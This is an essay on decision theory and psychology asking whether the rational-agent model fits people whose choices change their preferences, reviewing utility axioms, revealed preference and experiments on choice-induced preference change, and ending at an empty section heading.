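# Whether people can be modelled as rational agents when their choices change their preferences

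## What the rational-agent model assumes about preferences

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, given what they want and believe. Most work in the field, and most of economics, starts from the rational-agent model, in which a person ranks all possible outcomes in one consistent, stable order and picks the highest-ranked outcome they believe they can get. Economists use this model to forecast demand and to judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. Philosophers use it to work out what a person has reason to do and to infer people's aims from their conduct.

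In this picture, a person's ranking of the options comes before the choice. But choices often seem to change the ranking too. Someone who joins a choir for the company may, a year later, care mostly about the music. If one choice can change the ranking that guides the next, it is no longer obvious that a single ranking guides what a person does over a month, let alone a lifetime. Psychologists have looked for such changes in the laboratory, but what their results mean for the model depends on exactly what it assumes.

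### Preference and utility

To prefer one option to another, in the decision theorist's sense, is to want it more, all things considered. Take Ana, who has one free evening a week and prefers swimming to cycling and cycling to running. Theorists write x ≽ y for "the person wants x at least as much as y" and usually require two things of this relation:

- Completeness: for any two options, x ≽ y or y ≽ x. If both hold, the person is indifferent.
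- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

Ana's preferences meet both conditions if she also prefers swimming to running. She could then rank her options from best to worst and give each a number. A utility function is any numbering that gives preferred options higher numbers, so 2, 1 and 0 would work for Ana, and so would 100, 7 and −3. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the foundations of economics, stresses that these numbers show only the order of the options. Utility in this sense is not pleasure, and Ana is not trying to accumulate it. Calling her a utility maximiser means only that she never chooses an option when she ranks another feasible one higher.

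Completeness and transitivity are both disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example, against completeness, of a person who cannot rank the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. Its example against transitivity is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups is indifferent between them, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Defenders of transitivity reply with the money pump argument, that a person with circular preferences would pay a little for each of a series of trades and end up with what they started with and less money.

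These arguments are about the preferences a person holds at one moment. Somebody could satisfy both conditions on Monday and again on Friday, even if their ranking had changed in between.

### Uncertain outcomes

Most choices have outcomes that the chooser cannot be sure of. The standard rule is to weight the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up:

EU(act) = Σ p(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

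Suppose a student is deciding whether to apply to a university and puts her chance of acceptance at 0.4. She assigns a utility of 20 to making the effort and getting in, −10 to making the effort and being rejected, and 0 to not applying. Applying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, compared with 0 for not applying, so she should apply. With these utilities, she should apply if her chance of acceptance is anything above one in three.

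The size of the numbers now matters as well as their order. If failure were worth −20 to her, she would still rank the three outcomes the same way, but the sum would be −4 and she should not apply. Few people could report such quantities by introspection. Buchak explains in *Decision Theory* that they do not have to, because John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that preferences between gambles are enough to recover them. The result requires two conditions besides completeness and transitivity. First, if P is at least as good as Q and Q at least as good as R, some mixture of P and R must be exactly as good as Q. Second, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, must not reverse their order. Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility function, which is unique apart from its zero point and unit,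 as with a temperature scale. Leonard Savage extended the result in 1954 so that preferences determine the person's probabilities too.

### Inferring preferences from choices

Nobody can observe a ranking directly, so in the 1930s the economist Paul Samuelson proposed working from choices alone, an approach known as revealed preference. If Ana goes swimming when she could have gone cycling, she reveals that she likes swimming at least as much. Her choices are consistent under the weak axiom of revealed preference if, having once chosen x when y was available, she never chooses y but not x when both are available. If her choices from every relevant set of options obey the axiom, some complete and transitive ranking provably accounts for all of them.

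We can infer people's preferences from their choices only if we also know what they believed, so a ranking based on choices alone may not show what they prefer. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Romeo, who takes poison beside a sleeping Juliet because he believes she is dead. He would much have preferred to elope with her, which was in fact possible.

Real choices also wobble. Ana will sometimes run, and an analyst who insisted on the weak axiom would have to declare her inconsistent after one odd evening. The usual remedy is to suppose that better options are only chosen more often. In the logit model, which the textbook chapter *Discrete choice models* presents as the landmark of its field, the probability of choosing x is

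P(x) = exp(u(x)/τ) / Σ exp(u(y)/τ)

where the sum runs over all the available options and τ sets the amount of noise. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and τ = 1, Ana swims on about 67% of evenings, cycles on 24% and runs on 9%. As τ shrinks towards zero she nearly always swims; as it grows, the three shares even out. What the noise consists of is unsettled. Keane (2013), in *Panel Data Discrete Choice Models of Consumer Demand*, notes that economists tend to read it as passing tastes that the person knows about and the analyst does not, while psychologists tend to read it as real randomness in behaviour, and Keane knows of no convincing way to decide between them.

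### One source for all the choices

Both methods must pool choices from different occasions, because Ana has one free evening a week and makes only one choice on it. To find out how she ranks three activities, or to check whether she obeys the weak axiom, an analyst must compare her choices on different evenings. The comparison is informative only if her ranking was the same on those evenings. The noisy version lets individual choices vary, but it still assumes a stable ranking, because it estimates one set of utilities and one noise process from the whole record.

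The model assumes that preferences are stable, which is easy to miss because stability is not one of the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* points out that the axioms require consistency at a given time, so a conflict between today's preference and last month's is not evidence of irrationality. It adds that experiments reporting intransitive preferences have commonly confused change over time with inconsistency at one time. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* likewise finds nothing irrational in changing one's preferences, and treats stability as a working assumption that makes the theory usable. People whose preferences change can therefore still be rational, but their past choices may not reveal how they rank their options or predict what they will choose.

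### Choice-dependent utility

A utility function is choice-dependent if the person's own past choices alter it. Write u(t) for the utility function at time t and a(t) for the act chosen then. The next utility function is

u(t+1) = F(u(t), a(t))

where F is the rule by which acting changes wanting. The standard model is the special case in which F hands back u(t) whatever the person does. If F changes u(t) but ignores a(t), as when tastes shift with age, preferences change without being choice-dependent.

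Suppose Ana's utilities, now read as strengths of preference, start at 2 for swimming, 1 for cycling and 0 for running, and each outing adds 0.6 to the activity she chose. The pool closes for two weeks. She cycles on both weekly outings, since she prefers cycling to running, and this raises cycling's utility to 2.2. When the pool reopens, she has the same three options but goes cycling. If the pool had stayed open, she would still be swimming. Her choices are path dependent, meaning that what she chooses from the same options depends on her earlier choices.

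An analyst who pooled Ana's choices from before and after the closure would find that they violate the weak axiom. If the analyst fitted the logit model instead, it might give nearly equal utilities for swimming and cycling and a lot of noise, which would not describe Ana's preferences in either period.

Marketing researchers have long used a restricted version. Keane sets out the usual model of supermarket purchases, in which a brand's utility is the sum of the household's lasting taste for it, the value of its price and features, a passing shock, and a bonus γ if the household bought that brand last time. Households stick to brands, but this may be because their tastes differ permanently or because a passing taste lasts several weeks. Neither explanation requires a purchase to affect later ones. In the model, buying a brand changes later buying only if γ is not zero, and researchers seriously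 dispute whether purchase data can ever isolate γ.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a related but more general model. In it, how a person evaluates outcomes at the next step depends on how they evaluate them now, the state of the world and an action. That action is taken by an AI system that serves the person, whereas the equation above concerns people who change their own preferences.

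### Changes that look like a change of preference

Several ordinary things can make a person choose differently without any such F at work. The simplest is a change in circumstances. Someone who drinks coffee at seven in the morning and beer on a hot afternoon has not changed their mind about drinks, because a full description of each option includes the hour and the weather, and one ranking can cover both. (How far descriptions may be stretched in this way, in particular to take in past choices, is a question in its own right.)

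Random error, unlike choice-dependence, does not carry over from one choice to the next. If Ana's runs are pure noise, the chance that she runs next week is 9% whether or not she ran this week. If running has changed what she wants, the chance goes up. The two are harder to tell apart when the noise persists from week to week, which is why Keane's lasting moods are such a problem.

Economists often discuss impatience as a case of changing preferences. Chakraborty (2021), in *Present Bias*, defines present bias as preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later, but reversing that preference when both rewards are delayed equally. A person whose ranking of dated payments never changes can still show this pattern. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, tested how often present bias accounts for reversals. In one version, students chose between $100 and an amount from $99 to $110 paid a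 week later. They chose first with the earlier payment due immediately, then with it due in four or five weeks, and again once those weeks had passed.

More than half of the students ranked the payments the same way on both dates. About half of the others had shown no extra impatience for immediate money at the outset, so present bias cannot explain their reversals. Their preferences over payments had shifted between the two dates. Halevy suggests that unforeseen needs for cash may explain some of these shifts, which would make them another case of changed circumstances. Nothing in the design suggests that the students' earlier choices caused the shifts.

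The remaining case is learning, in which a person gains a new preference only because they have gained a new belief. Someone offered two lottery tickets will not care which they get. If they are then told that the left-hand ticket has won, they will strongly prefer it, but they wanted a winning ticket all along. People can also learn from their own choices, as when a shopper tries a brand and finds out how good it is. To an observer, this looks just like a case in which the purchase itself created the liking.

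### Fundamental and derived preferences

The lottery case depends on the distinction between derived and fundamental preferences. The wish for the left-hand ticket is derived because it rests on a wish to win and a belief about which ticket has won. A fundamental preference does not rest on other preferences together with beliefs. Learning, in the ordinary sense, changes derived preferences but not fundamental ones. Choice-dependent utility challenges the rational-agent model mainly when the choice changes a fundamental preference.

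Information can also change preferences, though not through inference. A sociable person who receives a letter about a death in the family may lose all taste for parties. The letter causes this change, but not by correcting a belief on which the taste for parties rested.

Perhaps no preference is fundamental, however. People usually want wealth, good looks and health, but not where these would provoke murderous envy, and even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream seems to hold only given certain beliefs. If every preference depends on beliefs in this way, there are no fundamental preferences for a choice to change.

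One answer is that a preference need not rest on a further preference, even if it would disappear in other circumstances. A chain of preferences, each resting on another, must also stop somewhere, go on forever or loop. A finite mind cannot hold an infinite chain, and a loop is a poor justification. It would be strange to prefer philosophy to finance because one prefers thought to money, and thought to money because one prefers philosophy to finance. People also report tastes that they have no further reason for. Someone who prefers the smell of old books to perfume may be able to trace the liking to a childhood favourite, but this explains what caused the liking without giving a reason for it.

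The argument against loops will not persuade anyone who thinks that preferences can support one another, but little here depends on it. Even if every preference depends on others, some changes in preference start with a belief and others start with a desire, and the standard theory explains only those that start with a belief.

### Three things "well modelled" can mean

Whether the rational-agent model fits people whose choices change their preferences depends on what the model is for. Buchak distinguishes three uses of decision theory. Psychologists use it descriptively, to predict people's choices. It can also be used normatively, to advise people on how they ought to act, or interpretively, to infer a person's state of mind, including what they want, from their actions.

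Ana's case shows that a ranking can predict someone's choices without settling how to advise her or showing what she is after. Once she prefers cycling to swimming, she will cycle every week, and a fixed ranking with cycling at the top will predict this without error, which is all the pool's manager needs. A friend advising her when the pool closes has a harder problem. The coming weeks of cycling are second-best by her present ranking, but they are what she would most like to be doing by the ranking she will have afterwards. The expected-utility formula takes only one utility function, so the friend would have to choose between the two rankings. Even a ranking that predicts Ana perfectly may be a poor guide to what she is after, because it may reflect little more than which facilities were shut one spring.

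Buchak (2009), in a review of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, notes that a person making a decision can reason only from their present preferences, whereas an observer who explains or assesses their conduct treats them as one agent across time. Bermúdez concludes that no version of decision theory can guide action, assess it and explain it all at once, and that none can do even one of these jobs properly. Buchak finds the first conclusion largely convincing but doubts the second, because a theory might be good for assessing choices even if the person making them can't use it.

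An older objection to the model is that "economic man" needs knowledge and computing skill that no actual organism has. The economist Herbert Simon made this objection in 1955 in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, where he proposed studying choice by reasoners with limited time, information and computing power, an approach he named bounded rationality in 1957. He suggested that people look for an option that is good enough. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the common reply that the expected-utility rule specifies which acts to choose but not how anyone arrives at them. This answers the objection about computation, but Simon also described economic man as having "a well-organized and stable system of preferences", and the reply does not show that people have one.

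## Whether choosing changes what people want

While economists were building the rational-agent model on the assumption that preferences are stable, psychologists were testing whether choosing changes them. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked people to rate household goods, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate everything again. On average, people rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected item lower. Psychologists call this widening gap the spreading of alternatives. For half a century they took it as evidence of choice-induced preference change, in which choosing makes people like the chosen item more or the rejected item less.

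The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, a theory Leon Festinger set out in 1957. It holds that people feel uncomfortable when their actions and opinions conflict, and try to remove the conflict. Someone who takes a toaster instead of a lamp gives up the lamp's good points and accepts the toaster's faults. Thinking better of the toaster and worse of the lamp relieves the discomfort. Brehm found more spreading after hard choices than after easy ones, as the theory would suggest, since choosing something you love over something you dislike should cause little discomfort. Other psychologists later reported spreading in choices between jobs and between smells, and in four-year-olds, capuchin monkeys and people with amnesia.

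### Spreading without any change

In 2010 Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that Brehm's experiment would give this result even if nobody's preferences ever moved. Suppose that a person's true liking is 6 for one poster and 5 for another, and that their ratings are right on average but wobble from one occasion to the next. The first time, both posters happen to get 5.5. The experimenter takes this for a tie and offers a choice between them, and the person picks the poster they like more. The second time, the ratings will on average be 6 and 5. The measured spread is

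(6 − 5.5) − (5 − 5.5) = 1

and yet the person likes both posters exactly as much as before.

This happens even if the choice is not fully reliable. If the person picks the better-liked poster 80% of the time, the average spread is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The average spread is zero only if the person chooses at random, or if the ratings contain no error, in which case posters with tied ratings are equally liked.

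Chen and Risen proved the general result from three assumptions: ratings are correct on average, they are not perfect, and choices depend at least partly on what people like. In the simplest case, everybody gives items x and y the same first rating, and neither is more popular overall. People will then, on average, prefer the item they choose. If nobody's preferences change, those who chose x will tend to rate x higher than y the second time, and those who chose y will tend to rate y higher. The experimenter counts both differences in favour of the chosen item, so the result is positive.

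Many researchers had included a control group that rated everything twice without choosing. This did not solve the problem, because they usually dropped the people who chose the item they had first rated lower, and could do so only in the group that made a choice. These people, about a quarter of the total, were the most likely to have second ratings that moved the other way.

The difference between hard and easy choices is also unreliable evidence for dissonance. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated people with fixed preferences who rated 80 items, chose within pairs and rated the items again. They ran the simulation 10,000 times. Ratings spread apart after hard choices and hardly at all after easy ones. The choice adds little information when the first ratings are far apart, because they already show which item the person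 prefers, but it is the only clue when those ratings are equal.

The error is easiest to see when a second choice replaces the second rating. Chen and Risen discuss a 2007 experiment in which Egan, Santos and Bloom let four-year-olds choose between two stickers they seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker and a third. The children took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, compared with 53% when the experimenter had chosen the first sticker for them. If a child picks sticker A over B, the possible rankings of A, B and the third sticker, C, are A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B. C is above B in two of the three, so a child whose preferences never change should take B about a third of the time, which is close to what the children did.

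### Removing the artefact

As a remedy, Chen and Risen had some people choose only after rating everything twice. A choice cannot affect ratings that came before it, so any spread in this group must be an artefact. Only the extra spread among people who chose after the first rating but before the second can be an effect of choosing.

In Chen and Risen's first study, 80 students ranked fifteen art prints twice, and each student chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Students who made this choice before the second ranking moved the two prints apart by 2.20 places on average. Students who chose after the second ranking had already moved them apart by 1.75 places, and the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance. If Chen and Risen had followed the traditional method, dropping only those choosers who went against their first ranking, they would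 have reported a significant effect.

The students in this study made twelve choices and expected to receive only one of the prints they picked, so they may have had little to feel uneasy about. In a second study, 100 students chose knowing that they would get the print they picked. The spread was 1.94 places for those who made their choices between the rankings and 0.94 for those who chose afterwards, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

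Another approach is to ensure that the choice contains no information about what people like. Izuma and Murayama describe an experiment in which Tali Sharot and colleagues told participants that the names of two holiday destinations would flash up too briefly to read. In fact only nonsense strings appeared, for two thousandths of a second. Participants picked a side and then found out which destination they had "chosen". Their ratings of these destinations rose, but ratings did not change when a computer chose. In *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression*, however, 44 people made blind choices between landscapes and their ratings did not change, although a small effect would be easy to miss with so few people.

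Researchers usually report these effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Izuma and Murayama pooled the four estimates that they thought had dealt with the artefact properly and got d = 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of studies that had not. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 studies that corrected for the artefact, with 2,191 participants. They got d = 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and found no sign that unpublished failures had inflated the estimate. This is compatible with Izuma and Murayama's estimate, which has an interval from 0.10 to 0.42.

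If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.40 means that the average score with the effect is higher than about 66% of the scores without it. So choosing does seem to affect ratings, about two thirds as much as the traditional experiments suggested.

### Choices that people only thought they had made

Experimenters can also separate choosing from prior liking by misleading people about what they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, showed 40 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For six of the pairs, the experimenter handed over the supposedly chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of these six, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected. Participants then rated both faces. Later they went through all the pairs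 again, without tricks, and rated every face separately.

Participants spotted only about a third of the swaps, even counting those who said at the end that something had seemed odd. Without a swap, they chose the same face the second time in 93.3% of cases. After a swap, they did so in only 56.6%. When they had not noticed the swap, the figure was 43.8%, so more often than not they chose the face they had first rejected. The separate ratings at the end shifted in the same direction. The artefact cannot explain this, because the experimenters decided which pairs to swap without regard to how much participants liked the faces.

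But participants had spent longer looking at the swapped face, and people often come to like things just by seeing more of them. Johansson and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which some participants looked at the rejected face for ten seconds without being led to believe they had chosen it. These participants went back to their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with about 62% after a swap, so exposure alone does not seem to account for the change.

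The choice cannot have produced the new preference here, because the participants had chosen the other face. Their belief that they had chosen this one, or the reasons they then gave for it, must have produced the preference, but the design does not separate these two causes. If the next utility function is F(u(t), a(t)), a(t) has to be the act that the person thinks they performed.

Johansson and colleagues think that this favours self-perception, Daryl Bem's theory that people work out their own preferences much as they work out other people's, by looking at what they do. A shopper who has forgotten that a shampoo was on special offer might remember buying it and conclude that they like it. Unlike dissonance, self-perception requires no discomfort. In related work by the same group, people's pupils widened when they noticed a swap but not when they missed one, which suggests that missed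 swaps did not trouble them. But the two theories make almost the same predictions in most experiments, and the group does not consider the question settled.

Infants seem unlikely to do much of either kind of reasoning about themselves. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports seven experiments with 189 infants who could not yet talk. After choosing between two options, the infants tended to avoid the rejected one when it was offered again. The researchers report that the pattern of results does not fit either of two other explanations: that the infants liked novelty, or that they had never liked the rejected option, which could be true of the four-year-olds with the stickers. If the researchers are right, choosing can change preferences in people who have little experience of making decisions and no developed idea of who they are.

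### Choosing between lotteries for money

Most of these experiments are quite unlike the choices that economists study. Participants rated how much they liked things, seldom had much to gain or lose, and in several experiments were deceived. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) looked for the effect in choices between lotteries with real prizes. They registered their plan and had a journal review it before they collected any data.

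To rule out the artefact, they had to randomise whether people first chose or rejected a given lottery, and they wanted to do so without tricking anyone. They therefore made the first choice obvious. One of their target lotteries paid £4.70 with probability 0.32 and £1.50 otherwise. Some participants saw it next to a slightly worse lottery, such as one with a top prize 20p lower, so anyone who prefers more money would choose the target. Others saw it next to a slightly better lottery and so would reject it. Everyone then chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse, in this case one that paid £3.70 with probability 0.38 and £1.70 otherwise. If choosing something makes people like it more, they should take the target more often after choosing it than after rejecting it.

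Each participant went through eight targets, and the computer picked one of their sixteen choices at random and paid out on it. Alós-Ferrer and Granic excluded 132 people who had picked an obviously worse lottery at least once, which left 586. On average, people took the target 6.05 times out of eight if they had chosen it before and 6.02 times if they had rejected it. A separate group who had never seen the targets took them 6.06 times.

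This is good evidence against a sizeable effect, though slightly weaker than Alós-Ferrer and Granic had planned. They had aimed for 650 people, which would have given an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2. In four of the eight pairs, people chose the target between 86% and 98% of the time whatever they had done earlier, which left little room for an increase. The other four pairs had plenty of room, but they showed no reliable effect either.

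Several differences between the experiments could explain why this result is so unlike the others. A lottery is fully described by its prizes and odds, whereas people may be less sure how much they like a face or a holiday destination, which gives them more reason to be guided by their earlier choices. The experiments also measured different things, and someone's rating of a snack can rise by a few points without changing which snack they would take. The difference in measures cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the swapped photographs changed people's choices as well as their ratings.

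The most important difference is probably that the first choice between lotteries involved no trade-off. Someone who takes an extra 20p gives up nothing, so they have no dissonance to reduce. They also learn nothing about their own tastes from taking it, since anybody would have. The result therefore counts against the idea that choosing something, for whatever reason, automatically makes people like it more. It is weaker evidence about choices that require giving something up. Alós-Ferrer and Granic agree that such choices need separate experiments, but they argue that the effect as psychologists have described it should have appeared in theirs.

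### Before the choice or after it

In both dissonance and self-perception theory, people act first and then bring their preferences into line with what they did. Lee and Daunizeau, in *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, suggest that much of the change happens before the choice. When people rate a snack on its own, they do it quickly and are not very sure of their rating. If they then have to choose between two snacks that seem equally good, they think harder, notice things they had overlooked, and revise their estimates until one snack is clearly ahead. They choose that one, and when they rate the snacks again they report the revised estimates. This explanation, known as value refinement, would also account for the lottery result, because deciding whether to take an extra 20p requires little thought.

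To test this, Lee and Daunizeau had 123 people rate 108 sweet snacks twice and choose between pairs of them. Ratings spread by 5.0 points among people who made their choices after the first rating and before the second, and by 2.6 among people who chose after both, so the artefact doesn't explain the whole spread. Participants also reported how sure they were of each rating and each choice. If people are refining their estimates, the spread should be largest where they were unsure of their first ratings, because there is more to revise. It should also be larger when they are more confident in their choice, because the revision has separated the options.

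Lee and Daunizeau argue that dissonance theory predicts the opposite in both cases. According to the theory, people should feel worst when they are certain that two snacks are equally good, and they should remain doubtful about the one they picked. The results matched what refinement predicts. But nobody had derived these predictions from dissonance theory before, and Lee and Daunizeau acknowledge that the theory's defenders might not accept them.

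Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, measured preferences more directly, while people were still choosing. Their 178 participants rated 100 snacks on a scale from 1 to 100, chose one snack from each of 50 pairs and then rated the snacks again. One group rated both snacks in each pair with sliders before clicking on the one they preferred. By then, the gap between their ratings of the chosen and rejected snacks had already widened by 4.0 points. In the final ratings, the gap was only 2.1 points wider than in the first ratings, the same increase as in a group that chose without sliders. A third group chose using only the sliders, and their gap widened by 6.5 points during the choice but was only 2.2 points wider in the final ratings.

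Much of the change is already there when people choose, and about half of it or more soon fades. The figure of 6.5 is probably too high, because people in that group could express a preference only by rating one snack above the other. This is less of a problem for the figure of 4.0, but even there some participants may have decided first and set the sliders to match.

Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, worked out how deliberation could have this effect. In a sequential-sampling model, a person takes in one noisy piece of evidence after another about two options and keeps a running total E of the difference:

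E(t+1) = E(t) + k(v₁ − v₂) + noise

Here v₁ and v₂ are the values of the options, k is how efficiently the person gathers evidence, and t counts moments within a single decision. The person chooses option 1 if E reaches a positive threshold and option 2 if it reaches the matching negative threshold. When the values are close, E drifts slowly and the noise has more influence, so hard choices take longer and are less predictable.

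In this basic version the values never change, and only noise can produce a spread. Lee and Pezzulo also tried versions in which pleasure and nutrition supply separate streams of evidence, and one in which some attributes start to count later than others. They give the example of someone who rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally highly because both are tasty. When this person has to choose between them, they can't decide on taste alone, so they also consider health and take the orange. They are still thinking about health when they rate the two again, and they rate the orange higher.

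Lee and Pezzulo ran the models with ratings and pairs of snacks from 457 people in two earlier studies. After hard choices, the average spread was 0.08 in the real data, 0.31 in the basic model and 0.23 in both versions with separate attributes. All the models therefore reproduced the spread after hard choices, but made it roughly three or four times too large. Only the versions with separate attributes reproduced the finding that ratings spread more when the two options have different strengths. Lee and Pezzulo calculated the simulated spread from the running total at the moment of choice, and had to assume that people's later ratings would reflect it. The simulations show that deliberation alone could produce the effect, but they don't rule out further changes after the choice.

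### What repeated choices reveal

If choosing changes people's preferences, the change should show in what they choose when offered the same options again. But people often answer an identical question differently for no lasting reason. Even without any card tricks, participants in the two experiments by Johansson and colleagues switched faces about 7% and 17% of the time. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people the same questions about lotteries several times, in some cases three times in a row after warning them of the repetition. A large majority gave different answers at least once, and some paid a small fee to let a coin decide. Their preferences are unlikely to have changed within a minute. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence by itself that preferences have changed, and researchers have to look for a pattern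 in when answers change.

*Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 30 people who each made 210 choices between snacks. The participants first stated how much they would pay, up to $3, for each of 60 snacks. They then chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. When the same pair came up twice, they were more likely to make the same choice if the two occasions were close together, which would not happen if their inconsistency were purely random error.

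Zylberberg and colleagues then fitted a simple rule to the choices. Each time a person chooses between two snacks, the chosen snack's value rises by δ and the rejected one's falls by δ. This is a choice-dependent utility with F written out in full. The best-fitting δ averaged $0.18. If a person values one snack at $1.50 and another at $1.40, choosing the second once would reverse their order, raising it to $1.58 and lowering the first to $1.32. A snack chosen on each of its first six appearances would be worth $1.08 more by the seventh.

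The rule worked better when applied to the choices in their true order than in reverse. If it were only correcting prices that people had misreported at the start, their real values would have been fixed throughout, and the rule should have worked equally well in either order. Zylberberg and colleagues found the same difference in a second dataset but not in a third, where participants had alternated between picking the snack they liked more and the one they liked less.

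So the values were changing, but the choices may not have changed them. Someone who craves salt for ten minutes will choose crisps several times, and their choices will be more consistent within those ten minutes than across the whole hour. Zylberberg and colleagues built a sequential-sampling model in which a snack's value wanders while the person thinks about it and carries over to its next appearance. In this model, the person's choice does not affect the value. When they applied their rule to choices simulated from the model, they still got a positive δ for every participant, and the rule still worked better with the choices in their true order.

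Keane's supermarket shoppers present the same difficulty, because a taste that lasts several weeks looks like an effect of the last purchase. Zylberberg and colleagues favour the view that values change during deliberation, but they say their data cannot determine whether values change then or after the choice. If their model is right, the $0.18 mostly measures how far people's values had drifted by the time they chose.

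### A new preference or a better estimate

The kind of change matters more for the rational-agent model than when it happens. The person who ends up preferring the orange cared about taste and health from the beginning. Their preference for the orange derives from these concerns, and the only change is that it now reflects both. An economist could treat the later rating as a better estimate of one stable ranking. Consistent with this, Lee and Daunizeau found that ratings from after the choice matched what people had chosen 79% of the time, compared with 69% for ratings from before it. But the match would also improve if people had adjusted their ratings to fit their choices.

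Refinement can also change people's ratings without making them more accurate. Lee and Pezzulo suggest that once someone has thought about an attribute, it comes to mind more easily the next time, even when they are rating a snack by itself. Suppose the person had chosen between the orange and a carrot instead of a chocolate bar. They would have decided by taste rather than health, and might then have rated the orange mainly for its taste. Their rating of the orange would depend on what they had last compared it with, and neither rating would be truer than the other. This is path dependence, but it might last only while the attribute stays in mind, which may not be long, given the fading that Lee and Holyoak observed.

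The swapped photographs are harder to explain as refinement. People nearly always stuck to their choices when nobody interfered, so those who came to prefer the face they had rejected were not getting closer to what they had liked all along. They might have had no real preference between the faces, but Johansson and colleagues object that similar swaps have worked on people's answers to moral questions and on their voting intentions, so this explanation implies that a great many apparent preferences are not real. That may be plausible for faces that people have looked at for four seconds, but it is much less plausible for political opinions. The explanation would not save the rational-agent model anyway, because people who started with no preference would still have acquired one from a false belief about what they chose.

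### What people buy after they move

Outside the laboratory, people also learn from consuming what they choose. According to the preference discovery hypothesis, which the economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996, people do not fully know their own tastes and discover them through experience. A first jar of olives can put someone off olives for good without changing any fundamental preference. Most of the experiments above exclude this learning, because participants did not eat the snacks or live with the posters before giving their second ratings. That helps isolate the effect of choosing itself, but it omits one of the main ways past choices affect later ones.

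The best field evidence comes from people who moved between American states. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (2012), Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow compared migrants' purchases of packaged goods with those of residents in their old and new states, where the leading brands often differ a good deal. Migrants face the same shops, prices and advertisements as their new neighbours, so if they still buy different brands, their past is probably the reason. When people moved, their purchases immediately shifted about 60% of the way from their old state's pattern to their new state's. The remaining gap took more than 20 years to halve and was still detectable after 50.

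The effects of choosing found in the laboratory do not last nearly as long. In the longest follow-up, Sharot and colleagues asked people to rate holiday destinations again three years after choosing between them, but Izuma and Murayama point out that Sharot's team did not report a significant difference from the control condition at that point. A single choice between two snacks may have very little effect, while drinking the same brand of coffee every morning for years creates a taste for it that remains after a move across the country.

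But the migrants' own choices may not have created this taste. People who grew up where a brand was dominant also saw its advertisements and ate it because their parents served it. Learning about local brands doesn't obviously explain such a long delay either, since a migrant could find out what the local coffee tastes like by buying one jar. But people who are content with the brand they know may never buy that jar, in which case their past purchases keep them loyal by limiting what they learn about other brands.

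## Keeping a fixed utility function by counting past choices as part of the outcome

An economist could accept that migrants stay loyal to the brands they grew up with, and that people come to prefer a face because they think they chose it, and still hold that each person has one unchanging utility function. The argument depends on how we describe the outcomes.

### Putting the past into the description

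The argument's first premise is that a utility function ranks fully described outcomes, so coffee at seven in the morning can rank differently from coffee at midnight. The second is that a full description includes what the person has done before, so cycling for the first time and cycling for the tenth time are different outcomes. The third is that a single function over outcomes described in this much detail will fit everything the person does.

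If preferences change by a definite rule, the last premise is true. Under the rule u(t+1) = F(u(t), a(t)), we can calculate a person's current utilities by starting with their first utilities and applying F once for each choice they have made. Their current utilities therefore depend only on their first utilities and their past choices. We can write v(a, h) for the utility of act a after history h. The function v stays the same as the history grows with each choice.

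For Ana, who gains 0.6 for an activity each time she does it, the function for cycling is

v(cycling, h) = 1 + 0.6 × (number of times she has cycled)

and the one for swimming is the same except that it starts from 2. The fixed function v accounts for her switch from swimming to cycling after the pool closed, and she no longer violates the weak axiom, because "cycling after two weeks of cycling" was not among her options at the outset.

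This defence gives up an assumption economists usually make, that the utility of what someone consumes today doesn't depend on what they consumed yesterday. *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016), a survey of how economists explain unstable preferences, traces this assumption to a 1937 model by Samuelson, who pointed out the model's limits himself. The assumption implies that eating Italian food last night makes no difference to whether you want Thai food tonight. Hardly anybody believes that, so we seem to lose little by dropping the assumption to keep the utility function fixed.

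### Music, heroin and fashion

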